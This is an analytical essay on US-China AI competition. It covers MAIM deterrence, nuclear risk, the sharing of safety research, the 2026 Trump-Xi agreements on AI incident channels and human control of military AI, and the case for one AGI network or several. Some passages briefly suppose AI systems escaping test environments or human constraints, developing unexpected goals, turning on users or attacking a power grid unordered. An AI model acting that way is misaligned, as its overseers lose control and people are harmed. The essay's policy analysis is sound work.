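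In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace. According to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, they warn that an American attempt to gain exclusive control of superintelligence could provoke fierce retaliation from China, perhaps a cyberattack. They think it unrealistic to expect rivals to "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide".

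Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each state would hold back from bidding for dominance because it expected its rivals to wreck the project. The rivals could begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and finally physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war.

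This kind of deterrence works only if states can tell when a rival is close to building an AI that would give it a decisive advantage. Satellites can find a large data centre such as Huawei's at Horinger, but they cannot show whether its chips are training an AGI or running a customer service chatbot. An important advance might also be a new training method that needs no unusual building.

False alarms could be common. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is within months of a decisive AGI, and that spies would raise the alarm 80% of the time if it were and 20% of the time if it were not. About five in six alarms would then be false. These numbers are only illustrative, but any government watching for a rare event with imperfect intelligence has this problem, and in this case a false alarm might lead it to bomb a commercial data centre.

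Sabotage might also cause only a short delay. If an attack destroyed half of the leading country's compute, and the country kept expanding its compute 3.3-fold a year, the recent rate, it would recover in about seven months. The attacker would then have to strike again, against a country that was expecting it. Copies of the model's weights could survive elsewhere, and several American companies have projects close to the frontier, so disabling one would not stop the others. Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it is a poor deterrent because the victim may think its own engineers made a mistake.

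MAIM probably describes fairly well what rivals would be tempted to do, but it is much weaker as a plan for stability. Nuclear deterrence relies on damage that everyone knows would be overwhelming, whereas the threat under MAIM is a delay of uncertain length.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons make a state that is behind in the AGI race safer and so reduce its need to attack early. If James Fearon is right that AGI would not let a state destroy all of a well-prepared opponent's missiles, China and Russia could lose the race and still deter an invasion. Mowshowitz, however, assumes that a sufficiently strong AI could upend nuclear deterrence. What governments believe may matter as much as who is right, because a government that feared for its missiles might disperse them, put them on higher alert or prepare to launch them at the first sign of an attack. Each of these steps would make an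 accidental war more likely.

Russia matters more to the risk of war than to the race to AGI. It has thousands of nuclear warheads, far more than China. An American AI that could track submarines or mobile missile launchers would threaten Russia even if Washington had built it for use against China. Russia could not respond with its own AI, so it might rely even more on nuclear threats. An agreement on military AI between only Washington and Beijing would not remove this danger.

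AI also gives officers less time to think. An essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warns that intelligent command systems speed up decisions and that an algorithm's misjudgement could quickly escalate a conflict. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026) adds that international law does not yet settle who is guilty of a war crime carried out by an autonomous weapon.

### What rivals can safely tell each other

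Rivals benefit from each other's safety research, because a disaster in one country could harm the other. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes cooperation on essential safety research much harder. The United States has tried to help a rival with safety before. In 1962 an American official publicly described the electronic locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt them.

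AI safety knowledge can be hard to separate from knowledge that makes models more capable. A government can describe an accident, such as a model escaping from its test environment, without explaining how to build the model. It can also share methods of testing for dangerous abilities while keeping the most dangerous test questions secret. Techniques for making a model follow its developers' intentions are harder to share because they can also make the model more useful. Researchers developed training on people's ratings of answers partly for safety, but it also helped make ChatGPT a popular product.

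Sharing information about software flaws is a promising way to start cooperating. The Qiushi essay reports that flaws in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026, and that governments' conflicting disclosure rules delayed the response. The United States and China use many of the same open models, so each has an interest in hearing about such flaws quickly. But a spy agency that discovers a flaw may prefer to keep it secret for use in an attack.

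*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, proposes that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. This would prepare for later inspections and help each side judge whether the other was approaching something catastrophic. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, two very hostile teams both cut their precautions when they learn they are almost level, which suggests that sharing this information could be dangerous. The exchange is therefore safest alongside an agreement on how to act on the information.

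Inspectors could count chips much more easily than they could monitor ideas. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks for ways to check that a country is obeying limits on research. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and few people can push the frontier forward, so inspectors could monitor large computing clusters and interview those people. This would become harder once AI automated research, because a government could then hide a research programme that employed very few people.

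### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the May summit set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and mentions no AI agreement from it.

The two governments went further at the September summit, establishing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreeing to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence" and said both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese government's account, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

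The channel's purpose is clearer than its rules. Neither side had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In mid-November, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026).

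Even without agreed thresholds, a communication channel could help if an American model attacked a Chinese power grid and Washington needed to explain that nobody had ordered it. Beijing might not believe the explanation, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack could say the same thing. Shared rules for preserving evidence would make such an explanation more credible.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But the next day Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

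Bessent described this agreement in two ways in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that no "major" operation should begin without a human. Under the second, narrower version, an army could let a drone choose its own targets once a general had started the operation. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Xi and Joe Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new agreement may cover more weapons. Neither government has published a way to verify the new agreement.

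In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He saw no conflict between competing for supremacy and agreeing on human control. This view is reasonable for a rule about launching attacks, which does not slow anyone's research, but it would be much harder to maintain for a limit on the speed of AI development.

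### Beijing's view of losing control

The Qiushi essay appeared on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

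This is a change of tone. As recently as 1 October, Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, described Beijing as dismissing some warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and seeing calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. But Chinese concern about the subject predates the essay. In September, the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks that worry researchers at Anthropic.

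The essay blames unnamed countries for using export controls to split the AI supply chain and for forming exclusive clubs. It says the resulting distrust has obstructed cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment, but it does not call for slower development. The criticism is self-serving, since China has its own export controls and coalition, but the distrust is a real problem for the United States. After spending four years trying to deny China chips, the US government will struggle to persuade it that a pause would be for everyone's safety.

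Qiushi proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. Officials could agree on these fairly easily, but neither side would learn much about controlling an AGI from a joint flood-warning system, and trust that takes a decade to build may come too late.

### One network or several

The first argument for having several networks is reliability. If a flaw made every copy of an American AGI stop working or turn against its users, a separate Chinese system might keep running and help repair the damage. Most computers in China kept running during the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024.

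This protection depends on the kind of failure. Suppose each network has a 10% chance of a serious failure, independently of the others:

| Number of networks | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |

If each network has an independent 10% chance of failing, the effect of having two depends on whether a working network can contain the damage from a broken one. If it can, the chance of disaster falls from 10% to 1%, because both would have to fail. If a single failure can ruin the whole world, for instance because an AI releases an engineered virus, the chance rises to 19%. Loss of control of an AGI could be either kind of failure, depending on how far ahead of everyone's defences the AGI was.

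The networks would not be independent either, because most Russian models began as Qwen and Chinese laboratories have trained on the answers of American models. The same flaw could therefore occur in all three countries. Rivalry would also raise each network's chance of failure. If racing doubled that chance from 10% to 20%, and failures were independent, the chance that at least one of two networks failed would be 36%, but the chance that both failed would be only 4%.

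Several networks also make it harder for one person or government to rule everyone. A president or company with the only AGI would have no equal abroad, and people who opposed them would have nowhere to go. With two AGIs, each power could resist the other's demands, and smaller countries could bargain with both. This is the best argument for division, but division protects states better than it protects their citizens. A government could use its own AGI to suppress dissent at home whether or not another government had one, and two dictatorships could coexist for a long time.

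A single network would be easier to govern because its managers could stop to test a model without worrying that a rival would overtake them, and inspectors would have only one organisation to watch. Those benefits depend on how the network became the only one. States could create it by agreement, as they did with CERN. If one state instead tried to gain sole control by outcompeting the others, its rivals would have the strongest reason to attack just before it succeeded.

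An intermediate arrangement would keep two networks but limit how fast each could develop AI. It would preserve some protection against a single ruler and remove much of the pressure to skip precautions. Because only the United States and China are close to controlling the whole AI stack, only two governments would have to agree on the most important limits. They would also need to verify compliance. *The Closing Window* recommends keeping the chip supply chain concentrated, since governments can track advanced chips much more easily while only a few firms make them. If China develops its own lithography machines and memory, partly in response to American controls, inspectors will have two supply chains to watch, and neither government will be able to enforce a limit by cutting off the other's chips.
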